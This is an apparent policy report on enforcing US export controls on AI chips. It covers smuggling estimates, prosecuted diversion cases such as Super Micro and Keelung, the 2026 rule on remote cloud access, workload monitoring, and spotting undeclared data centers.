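Sellers hold most of the information needed for these checks, but they have little reason to examine it closely. They face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about the violation. Grunewald and Fist conclude that the law rewards sellers for knowing as little as possible. BIS says that exporters may not "self-blind", but it can enforce this only if it is willing to punish companies that ignore obvious warnings.

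### Estimating how many chips reached China

In 2023 Grunewald and Fist thought that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips into China that year. After journalists uncovered a much larger trade, they estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They ran a simulation that drew thousands of random values for each unknown number and combined two smuggling routes:

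- *Small dealers:* 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.
- *Cloud companies acting as fronts:* one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them.

The authors gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the whole model was wrong.

Multiplying the midpoints of the first route's ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. But the news reports the authors collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which would make the total 15,000. They used this average as the low end of their range because a few reported deals were far larger. Most of the estimate therefore depends on how often such large deals happen, and journalists are more likely to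 hear about those. The authors also admit that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

The two largest alleged cases known today instead involve bulk purchases by a single company in Southeast Asia. This resembles the second route, which Grunewald and Fist had considered unlikely. The two cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of suspected diversions through 2025.

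Two later estimates cover 2025. Epoch AI compares its own with one from the newsletter ChinaTalk, giving 90 percent intervals for all three:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

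The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of vendors in 2024 and much of its range for their sales. An error in those inputs would affect all three estimates.

Epoch AI's second calculation divides the amount of smuggling in known cases by the share of all smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes this share is most likely about 25 percent but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. It drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud for the 25 percent figure, because nobody has measured the share for chips. For the same known cases, a share of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a share of 80 percent.

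## How known chip smuggling cases came to light

Known smuggling cases give a rough idea of how long diverters operate before anyone stops them. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have released dates, quantities and methods for several cases, although much of this is still only alleged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

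In the table, the detection delay runs from the first diversion to the first known official action. It is an upper limit, because investigators may have known earlier and kept quiet.

| Case and legal status | First diversion | First known sign | Who noticed | First known official action | Already gone | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa (indictment) | October 2024 or later | Real estate company with no property deals buys AI chips (economic) | Unknown | Officers stop two later shipments, date unknown; charges in November 2025 | About 400 A100s | At most 13 months |
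| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston (guilty plea) | October 2024 or later | Shell company pays with money from China (economic) | Unknown | Arrest in May 2025 | Unclear, perhaps under $60 million | At most 8 months |
| Super Micro (one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive) | 2024 | Rapid growth in one customer's orders (economic) | Super Micro's compliance team, date unknown | Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 | At least $510 million | 1–2 years; about 7 months for the spring 2025 shipments |
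| Keelung, Taiwan (indictment) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Coast Guard photographs servers on May 20, 2026 | 74 servers | Unknown |
| Megaspeed, Singapore (investigation) | None established | "Suspicious activity", kind unknown | US Commerce Department | Investigation opens in 2024 | None established | No basis for a figure |
| TSMC dies at Huawei (no prosecution in the record) | Unknown | TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor, October 2024 (technical) | TechInsights, a chip analysis company | US order to TSMC to halt some shipments, November 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |

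No case in the table is known to have been discovered within the 120 days that the suggested standard for chips would allow. The Houston case might qualify, but only if agents knew about it months before the arrest.

### Shipments stopped in Tampa, Houston and Keelung

In the Tampa case, prosecutors accuse four people of using Janford Realtor as a front to send Nvidia chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the alleged conspiracy began in September 2023 and that the first two shipments left between October 2024 and January 2025. Counting from September 2023 would double the delay to 26 months, even though no chips were shipped during the first 13.

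Those two shipments contained about 400 A100s. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the loss was roughly 130 H100-equivalents, far below a threshold of 1,600. Officers stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s, so they knew about the scheme before the charges became public. The defendants received more than $3.8 million from China. A bank could have seen these payments at the time, but it is unknown whether they alerted anyone.

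The Houston case was larger. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Alan Hao Hsu and his company bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and lied about them on shipping documents. The company had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors tied to China. Prosecutors say Nvidia's markings were removed at a US warehouse and the goods were relabeled with a made-up brand, SANDKYAN.

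The US attorney said agents had seized chips worth millions of dollars and kept about $100 million more from going overseas. If both amounts are part of the $160 million, chips worth less than $60 million had left the country. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 2,000 chips, close to the quantity in the suggested standard.

Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025 and he had been convicted by November, but the court did not unseal the records until December 8. For more than six months after the arrest, an outside analyst would have counted the scheme as undetected.

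In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on August 24, 2026, over an order for 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) carries an Associated Press report on where the servers went:

- 50 reached China through Indonesia
- 16 went there directly
- 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong
- 56 never left Taiwan

The 74 servers that reached China held eight B300 chips each, or 592 in total. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the loss was about 1,350 H100-equivalents, and a system designed to detect a loss of 1,600 H100-equivalents would have missed it.

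The sellers required buyers to be on an approved list and to promise not to resell, and an order of about eight servers or more called for an on-site check. *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a report by the trade publication Digitimes, describes how the scheme allegedly got around these rules. Flying Tiger, a server trading company, obtained approval and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered through a distributor, which kept Super Micro from examining the buyer closely. Prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips.

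It is not clear who first noticed the diversion. Super Micro says that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees, but that doesn't establish that it was the first to report the diversion. The earliest dated official action is a Coast Guard photograph of the servers in a Keelung warehouse on May 20, published in Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*. The charges followed about three months later. According to Focus Taiwan, they are for breach of trust and forgery, so they concern the deception of companies and the documents used for it.

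In all three cases, the authorities acted while they could still reach some of the goods. Late discovery can therefore still be useful when smugglers work in batches, because stopping later batches is easier than recovering earlier ones.

### Cases with too few dates

Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, obtained chips made by TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Chinese companies can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to order chips from such manufacturers. They can also understate how powerful a design is, so that the manufacturer doesn't recognize it as a controlled chip.

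Counting Nvidia servers would never reveal this kind of diversion, because it happens before a chip is installed in a server or listed in a data center's inventory. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, discovered it in October 2024 by examining the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, in a Huawei AI processor. By then Huawei already had the chips. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. A US rule of January 2025 moved the check to before export by pressing factories to have approved designers or packaging companies confirm a chip's performance.

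Two more US cases also lack the dates needed to calculate a delay. In Los Angeles, prosecutors describe shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that looked valid when the shipments left. Exports to those countries did not need a license at the time, so officials had no application to question. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* mentions the arrest in California of a technology executive in connection with $300 million worth of Nvidia servers. In November 2026, the US government counted 17 defendants in six investigations, one more investigation than EconoTimes describes.

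### The Super Micro audits

In March 2026, US prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California: co-founder and board member Wally Liaw, Taiwan manager Steven Chang and an outside broker, Willy Sun. The company is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw.

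The alleged route ran through a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors have not said that all of those servers reached China, but at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the intermediary was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

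Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, says the team put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space.

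In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and the auditors saw non-working replicas. The conspirators allegedly set up thousands of these in the warehouses where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also says one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 19. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers, then put the dummies back in Super Micro's boxes. During the inspection, prosecutors say, Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

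If the allegations are true, the August count appears to have failed. It is less clear whether the December inspection also failed, because the officer may have believed Sun, or investigators may already have suspected fraud and wanted to see what Company-1 would show them. It is unknown who owned the cameras or when investigators first saw the recordings. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, about three months after the inspection.

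At an assumed $400,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million buys about 10,200 chips, close to the 10,000 smuggled chips in the earlier example. Those chips needed 119 days for shipping, installation and a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If the 119 days began on May 15, 2025, the training run could have ended by September 11. The August audit fell within that period, but the inspection came more than three months after it ended.

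If a response takes 60 days, even a successful August audit would have been late, because the authorities would have needed to discover the diversion by July 13. Discovery in August could still have prevented further sales to Company-1, and a hold on deliveries doesn't require a court. Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", according to the AP report on the arrests. The alleged sequence of events supports that description of the eventual arrests, but not of the speed of detection.

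Super Micro's chief executive says that the defendants deceived the company. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that a review by the company's independent directors found in August 2026 that current senior management had not known of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president until the case became public.

### A check that dummy servers could not pass

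Both inspections allegedly relied on boxes, labels and answers from company representatives, all of which Company-1 could prepare. Counting labels is a weak test of such a buyer. If, for example, honest buyers pass 98 percent of the time and smugglers with good replicas pass 90 percent of the time, a pass should hardly reduce suspicion.

The most direct remedy is for the inspector to choose servers at random, connect them to power and give them a short computing task. Testing one server is enough if they are all replicas, and if only a tenth of 2,107 servers are replicas, testing 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Each server needs about 8 kilowatts, so a warehouse may not have the right power supply, but the inspector can take the chosen machines to a nearby data center. The inspector must keep them in sight on the way, or the buyer could swap in real ones.

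Inspectors can use the secret key that location checks rely on for a stronger test than reading a sticker. The chip signs a message with its key, and the manufacturer confirms that the signature matches the serial number on the invoice. Someone can move a sticker to a replica with a hair dryer, but can't move a key stored in silicon that way. A replica could still secretly relay the message to the real chip in China, so the inspector should also time the reply.

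Auditors could also have checked the leases without entering the warehouse. At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers hold 16,856 chips and need about 17 megawatts. Few sites can supply that much power, and the landlord and the electricity company would know whether they had agreed to provide it. Auditors would have had to look up the contact details themselves, because a buyer who forges a lease can also provide a false phone number.

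Company-1 could have replied that the servers were waiting for a data center to open. At $400,000 each, 2,107 servers cost about $840 million, and chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. A construction delay can explain idle servers, but the seller should then withhold further deliveries until the first ones are running.

These tests are unreliable if the suspects choose the tester. In both the Super Micro and Keelung cases, prosecutors accuse people inside the supply chain of helping to defeat the controls. The compliance team, or BIS, should therefore appoint the inspector and receive the results directly, and sales managers should not be able to release a shipment on hold. BIS was independent of Super Micro in December, but Company-1 still had time to prepare its warehouse. An unannounced visit would have made that harder, though US officials often need the host government's cooperation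 to visit abroad.

### Conflicting accounts of Megaspeed

Megaspeed has also passed inspections, at least by its own account. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that they were investigating the Singaporean cloud company. Their statement, as reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, gives the following sequence:

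- *2024:* The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion and opens an investigation.
- *May 2025:* Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- *June 2025:* Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- *Afterwards:* The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

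Singapore's police and customs started their own investigation in February 2025, Head Topics reports. Officials therefore had their first suspicions almost two years before the US government publicly confirmed them.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had "confirmed" there was no evidence of violations. Nvidia says that investigators examined and "debunked" the claims in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The US statement supports the claim that an inspection took place, but an open criminal investigation suggests that the inspection did not settle the matter.

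Nvidia's position is also hard to reconcile with its own "no sell" list, unless the listing was a precaution taken before it finished its review. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, citing The New York Times, reports trade records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion in AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. That period ends eight months after the listing. The later deliveries may have come from other sellers or from older orders, or Nvidia may have lifted the restriction.

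Authorities in Southeast Asia have established less than either side claims. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and its trade minister said in November that he had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants.

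An analyst should therefore record Megaspeed as a case suspected since 2024, with no confirmed diversion. The gap of about 50,000 chips between its imports and Nvidia's catalog is still a good reason to investigate. *Nvidia-Affäre* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to take a full inventory of its chips and review its compliance. After the alleged deception at Company-1, the inventory will be convincing only if the firm tests working machines and explains where any missing ones went.

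### Bias in the known cases

The delays in known cases make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out schemes that nobody has discovered. Suppose smugglers run 40 schemes and the authorities discover ten, six of them within a year. That is 60 percent of the known cases discovered within a year, but only 15 percent of all the schemes.

Comparing recent known cases with older ones also makes detection seem to have become faster, even if nothing has changed. By December 2026, a scheme that began in January 2026 can appear in the record only if somebody discovered it within 11 months, while one that began in January 2024 has had almost three years to come to light. It would be fairer to use the same period for both years, for example by counting the schemes discovered within 11 months of their start, although the total number of schemes would still be unknown.

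Secrecy can make detection look slower than it was. Investigators who learn of a scheme may watch it for months to identify the buyers, and courts may seal the records after an arrest, so the public dates can be later than the date of detection. Schemes missing from the record have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to assume that the two cancel, since nobody knows the size of either.

The measured detection delay also depends on the start date chosen. Prosecutors date a conspiracy from the earliest agreement they can prove, which may be long before any chips move. In the Super Micro case, they put the start at about October 2023, but the purchases they describe were in 2024 and 2025. To compare detection with conversion time, an analyst needs the date of each shipment and a separate delay for each large batch.

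Known cases are also a poor guide to which indicators work best. Court documents describe the evidence that proves a crime, such as bank transfers and false labels, but prosecutors may leave out the tip or intelligence report that started the investigation. Somebody could have noticed the shell company in Houston as a warning sign, but it may have become important only once agents were already watching Hsu.

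Finally, prosecutors can most easily bring cases with a link to their own country. The Houston scheme had a supplier in North Carolina, the Tampa scheme had a local front company, and payments in the Super Micro case passed through banks in New York. A dealer who buys chips from one foreign company and sells them to another leaves fewer records that a US court can obtain, so such trades are probably underrepresented among known cases.

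## Detecting prohibited use of rented computing power

A barred company that rents chips abroad can use them without smuggling anything. It sends programs and data over the internet and gets back a trained model or the model's answers. The chips stay at their declared location, so the customs declaration is true, an end-use check finds every server, and a location signal matches the export papers.

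The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Many of these rentals began while BIS's published advice appeared to allow them, so the estimate doesn't measure diversion.

### What a data center can see

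The best evidence is in the data center's business records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that the usage data operators already collect for billing are enough to roughly identify the type of work.

| Record | When the operator has it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | Before the contract | Parent company in a restricted country | Front companies |
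| Payment | First invoice | Somebody else is paying | Groups often pay through one company |
| Chips reserved | Booking | Whether the rental is near a legal limit | Customer can split the order |
| Duration | Booking, then daily | Largest possible training run | Extensions are routine |
| Network pattern | Hours to days | Whether the servers share one job | Scientific simulations can look similar |
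| Power draw | Minutes | Whether the chips are busy | Says little about the purpose |

The number of chips and the rental period together limit how much training a customer can do. At 40 percent utilization, 2,000 H100s rented for 60 days can perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $17 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per hour. If a company with no revenue wants to rent that much, the provider has good reason to ask who is paying.

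### The US rule of November 2026

BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that position by requiring a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes 22 countries in all, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

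It takes fewer newer chips than H100s to reach the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough. The limit applies to all of a data center's barred customers combined, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would exceed it. But TPP measures speed, so a customer who stays just below 12 million can keep the chips indefinitely and complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

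BIS counts data centers as one when physical or digital links let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a barred company or supplies models to it.

"Knowledge" is broad in US export law and, as Jones Day notes, includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

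The duty continues after delivery. If a data center starts serving barred customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS doesn't define "significant volume", although A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), thinks it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP. The license applications should give BIS its first systematic list of large rentals to Chinese companies. During those 90 days, a customer with 10,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10^25 FLOP.

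BIS also says that a 2023 control already required a license for chips sent to a data center where a barred company uses more than half of the computing power. That test covers small sites. A company renting 500 of a data center's 900 H100s is below 12 million TPP but uses 56 percent of the capacity. BIS advises companies that have violated the 2023 control to disclose the violation voluntarily, which could reveal past rentals, though operators who relied on the earlier advice may feel they have nothing to disclose.

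The data center limit doesn't apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content for users, if the supplier files a report with BIS. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. An internet company could therefore rent thousands of chips to rank videos and also use them to train a language model at night. The operator would have to monitor what the chips were running to notice.

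The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. BIS decides each application case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month.

Two weaknesses could limit the evidence that the rule produces. First, it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and anyone who owns at least 25 percent of them, and to report foreign customers' large training runs, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024). Second, BIS may lack the power to impose every part of the rule. WilmerHale raises this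 doubt because BIS had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed it. A court might strike down the controls on renting out chips but uphold those on shipping them.

### One customer, three providers

Suppose a Chinese company has subsidiaries in three countries, and each rents 500 H100s from a different provider. Each provider supplies about 7.9 million TPP, well below the limit. Together the subsidiaries rent 1,500 chips with 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the limit. They could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 193 days if splitting it across the three sites caused no loss of efficiency.

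None of the three seems to need a license, as long as the sites are not linked and no subsidiary uses more than half of its provider's capacity. That could change if the company itself connects the sites to train one model, because sharing a workload might make them linked data centers. Each provider, however, would see only its own third of the traffic.

A customer can end up in this position without intending to hide anything. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an analyst said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

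Several parties could add up the parts, each with a different gap:

- A server maker that supplied all three providers could compare their customer records, but it may have collected them months earlier, when it sold the servers.
- A bank could notice one parent company paying all three bills. It would know the sums but perhaps not the number of chips.
- Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would show how large a site is without identifying its customers.
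- BIS could ask every supplier for the screening records and match the customers' ultimate parents. It is the best placed of the four, provided that it asks and the records name the real parent.

A regular report to BIS would close most of the gap. If providers had to report every customer with at least 100 H100-equivalents, along with its ultimate parent, the company in the example would have to spread its rentals across 16 providers to stay out of the reports. The reports should also add up chip-hours over a period such as twelve months, because a count on a single day would miss a customer who moves from provider to provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises treating seemingly separate cloud customers as possible partners who divide up the work, either at the same time or one after another.

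### Telling training from other work

An operator can learn a lot about what a customer is running by measuring network traffic, chip use and storage, without opening the customer's files. While a large model is training, all the servers repeatedly calculate for a moment and then exchange results. Traffic between them is heavy and regular, little data leaves the building, and the chips stay busy day and night for weeks. The system periodically saves a copy of the whole model, which appears as a burst of writing to storage. Servers that answer users' questions exchange more data with the outside world, and their load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

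Researchers have also proposed more direct signs. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while ordinary use does not, so a monitor could look for training by checking whether the values in memory change, without recording the values themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as moderately feasible, with an estimated development time of less than three years. It gives a low rating to identifying training by its numerical precision. Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although training was once thought to need more precise numbers than running a model.

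Published tests are encouraging, but they covered easier tasks than detecting a large training run for a barred customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2022 study by Weiss and colleagues, whose classifiers were 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. The classifiers only had to recognize the type of model, and the result may not hold on the largest commercial clusters. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a related effort to identify unknown jobs in computing centers. It was meant to help operators match jobs to suitable hardware and reduce waste, so users had no reason to disguise their work.

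A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many violations a classifier misses or how many innocent customers it flags. If 95 percent of jobs are permitted, a classifier that never raises an alarm is 95 percent accurate but detects no prohibited use. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent customers, a provider with 10,000 innocent customers would have 500 false alarms to investigate. If the provider checked only customers renting more than 500 chips, and 50 of the innocent customers did so, it would have two or three. Classification is therefore most practical for large rentals, which are also the most important to check.

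Deliberate deception is harder to detect, because customers may add misleading activity or divide a job among accounts and providers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to such deception among the unsolved questions. Classifiers also need regular retraining as chips, software and training methods change. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests combining the meters with a customer's declaration of what the chips are for, and following up when the classifier is unsure. For example, an operator could ask why a customer who declared a recommender system has produced weeks of traffic typical of language model training.

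Most of the US rule, though, depends less on the type of work than on who is behind it. A classifier may show that a Singaporean company is training a large model, but it can't show that the model is for a client in Shenzhen, so the operator still needs contracts and ownership records.

### Privacy and commercial objections

Customers rent computing power partly on the understanding that the provider won't look at their work. Metering is much less intrusive than reading files, but it still reveals when a company starts a major training run and roughly how large the run is. As with location records, a provider can keep the readings in-house and report only the customers who exceed a threshold. It can also delete readings after a few months. Providers already hold much of this information for billing, so the added intrusion comes mainly from using it in new ways and sharing it.

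The customer checks raise a different problem. The rule makes data centers share information about their customers with chip and server suppliers, which may also sell to those customers directly. BIS could instead let an independent auditor or its own staff receive the names and tell the supplier only whether the data center has passed. That would protect trade secrets better and put all the names in one place, where someone could tally them across data centers.

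Strict checks may also drive customers to other chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, although the companies are still waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Supporters can answer that scarce and weaker domestic chips will slow these companies down, which is the purpose of the controls. But the shift would make detection harder, because a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves records with a foreign operator, which it doesn't do when it uses Huawei chips at home.

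### Monthly reports and continuous monitoring

The monthly reports for the five countries are due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review (2026), they list the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, along with the product, quantity, computing power and date. They cover shipments, so a customer who rents the chips six months later doesn't appear in them.

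A similar report on rentals would be fast enough for some cases. The table assumes that reports arrive as soon as each period ends and that an official needs 14 days to review them. It compares the longest delay with the suggested 120 days for discovering 1,600 chips and with the 29 days that 10,000 rented chips would take to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Reporting | Longest delay, including review | 1,600 chips within 120 days? | 10,000 chips within 29 days? |
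|---|---|---|---|
| Daily meter readings | 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly | 45 days | Yes | No |
| Quarterly | 106 days | Yes, barely | No |
| Yearly | 379 days | No | No |

Monthly reports would therefore be enough for rentals of one or two thousand chips, and regulators could reserve continuous monitoring for the few customers with many more. Even with daily readings, the 10,000-chip run would be half finished on day 15 if an official had to review every case before the operator could suspend the account. An operator that reviewed its own alarm in three days could suspend the account on day 4, with about 14 percent of the run done.

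Meters can't help an operator discover a hidden owner sooner. If a Chinese company buys an approved customer in March and the operator next checks the customer's ownership in December, the change goes unnoticed for nine months, even if the operator takes meter readings every minute. Operators could shorten this delay by requiring customers to report a change of owner within days and by checking company registries every month for their largest accounts.

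## Finding undeclared data centers

Usage meters and customer checks work only in data centers that the authorities know about. To find an undeclared one, the authorities have to start with external signs, namely the buildings, cooling equipment, power supply and heat. These signs are obvious at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and almost absent at one with 100.

### Signs visible from outside

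Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling on the same scale as its power supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize the equipment in satellite images whose pixels cover 50 centimeters or less:

- *Data halls* are the largest buildings on the site and usually have flat, pale roofs. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.
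- *Substations* are gray lots with steel frames and transformers. In hot countries they may be indoors.
- *Cooling towers* stand in blocks with large round fans on top.
- *Air-cooled chillers* look like rows of boxes with many small fans, which generally show up only in images sharper than 30 centimeters.
- *Backup generators* are long, thin boxes without fans, lined up close to the hall.

The amount of cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. For Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, an Epoch AI model based on this equipment estimates 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity is 300 megawatts. An estimate this broad can distinguish a giant site from a medium-sized one, but it can't show whether an operator has understated its chip count by a fifth.

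Documents can add detail to what images show. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, combines images with regulatory filings and chip data to estimate the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. The operator of a hidden site would avoid filing such documents. Even in the United States, state and local laws differ on what construction information is public, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

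Infrared cameras can add evidence that a building is in use. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is hard to mask. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu claims that its satellites can often see a data center start operating days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells these images, and its claim is about sites that customers already want to watch. Heat also doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a model or mining cryptocurrency.

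### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten rate three physical detection methods for data centers of four sizes. The ratings in the table apply to sites that nobody is hiding.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Satellites | Aircraft | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or rows of chillers | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | Work | Work | Work partly |
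| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If the builder does try to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten expect all three methods to work only partly for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail for one with 10,000 or fewer.

The drop between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents occurs because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container with the kind of air conditioners found on small commercial buildings.

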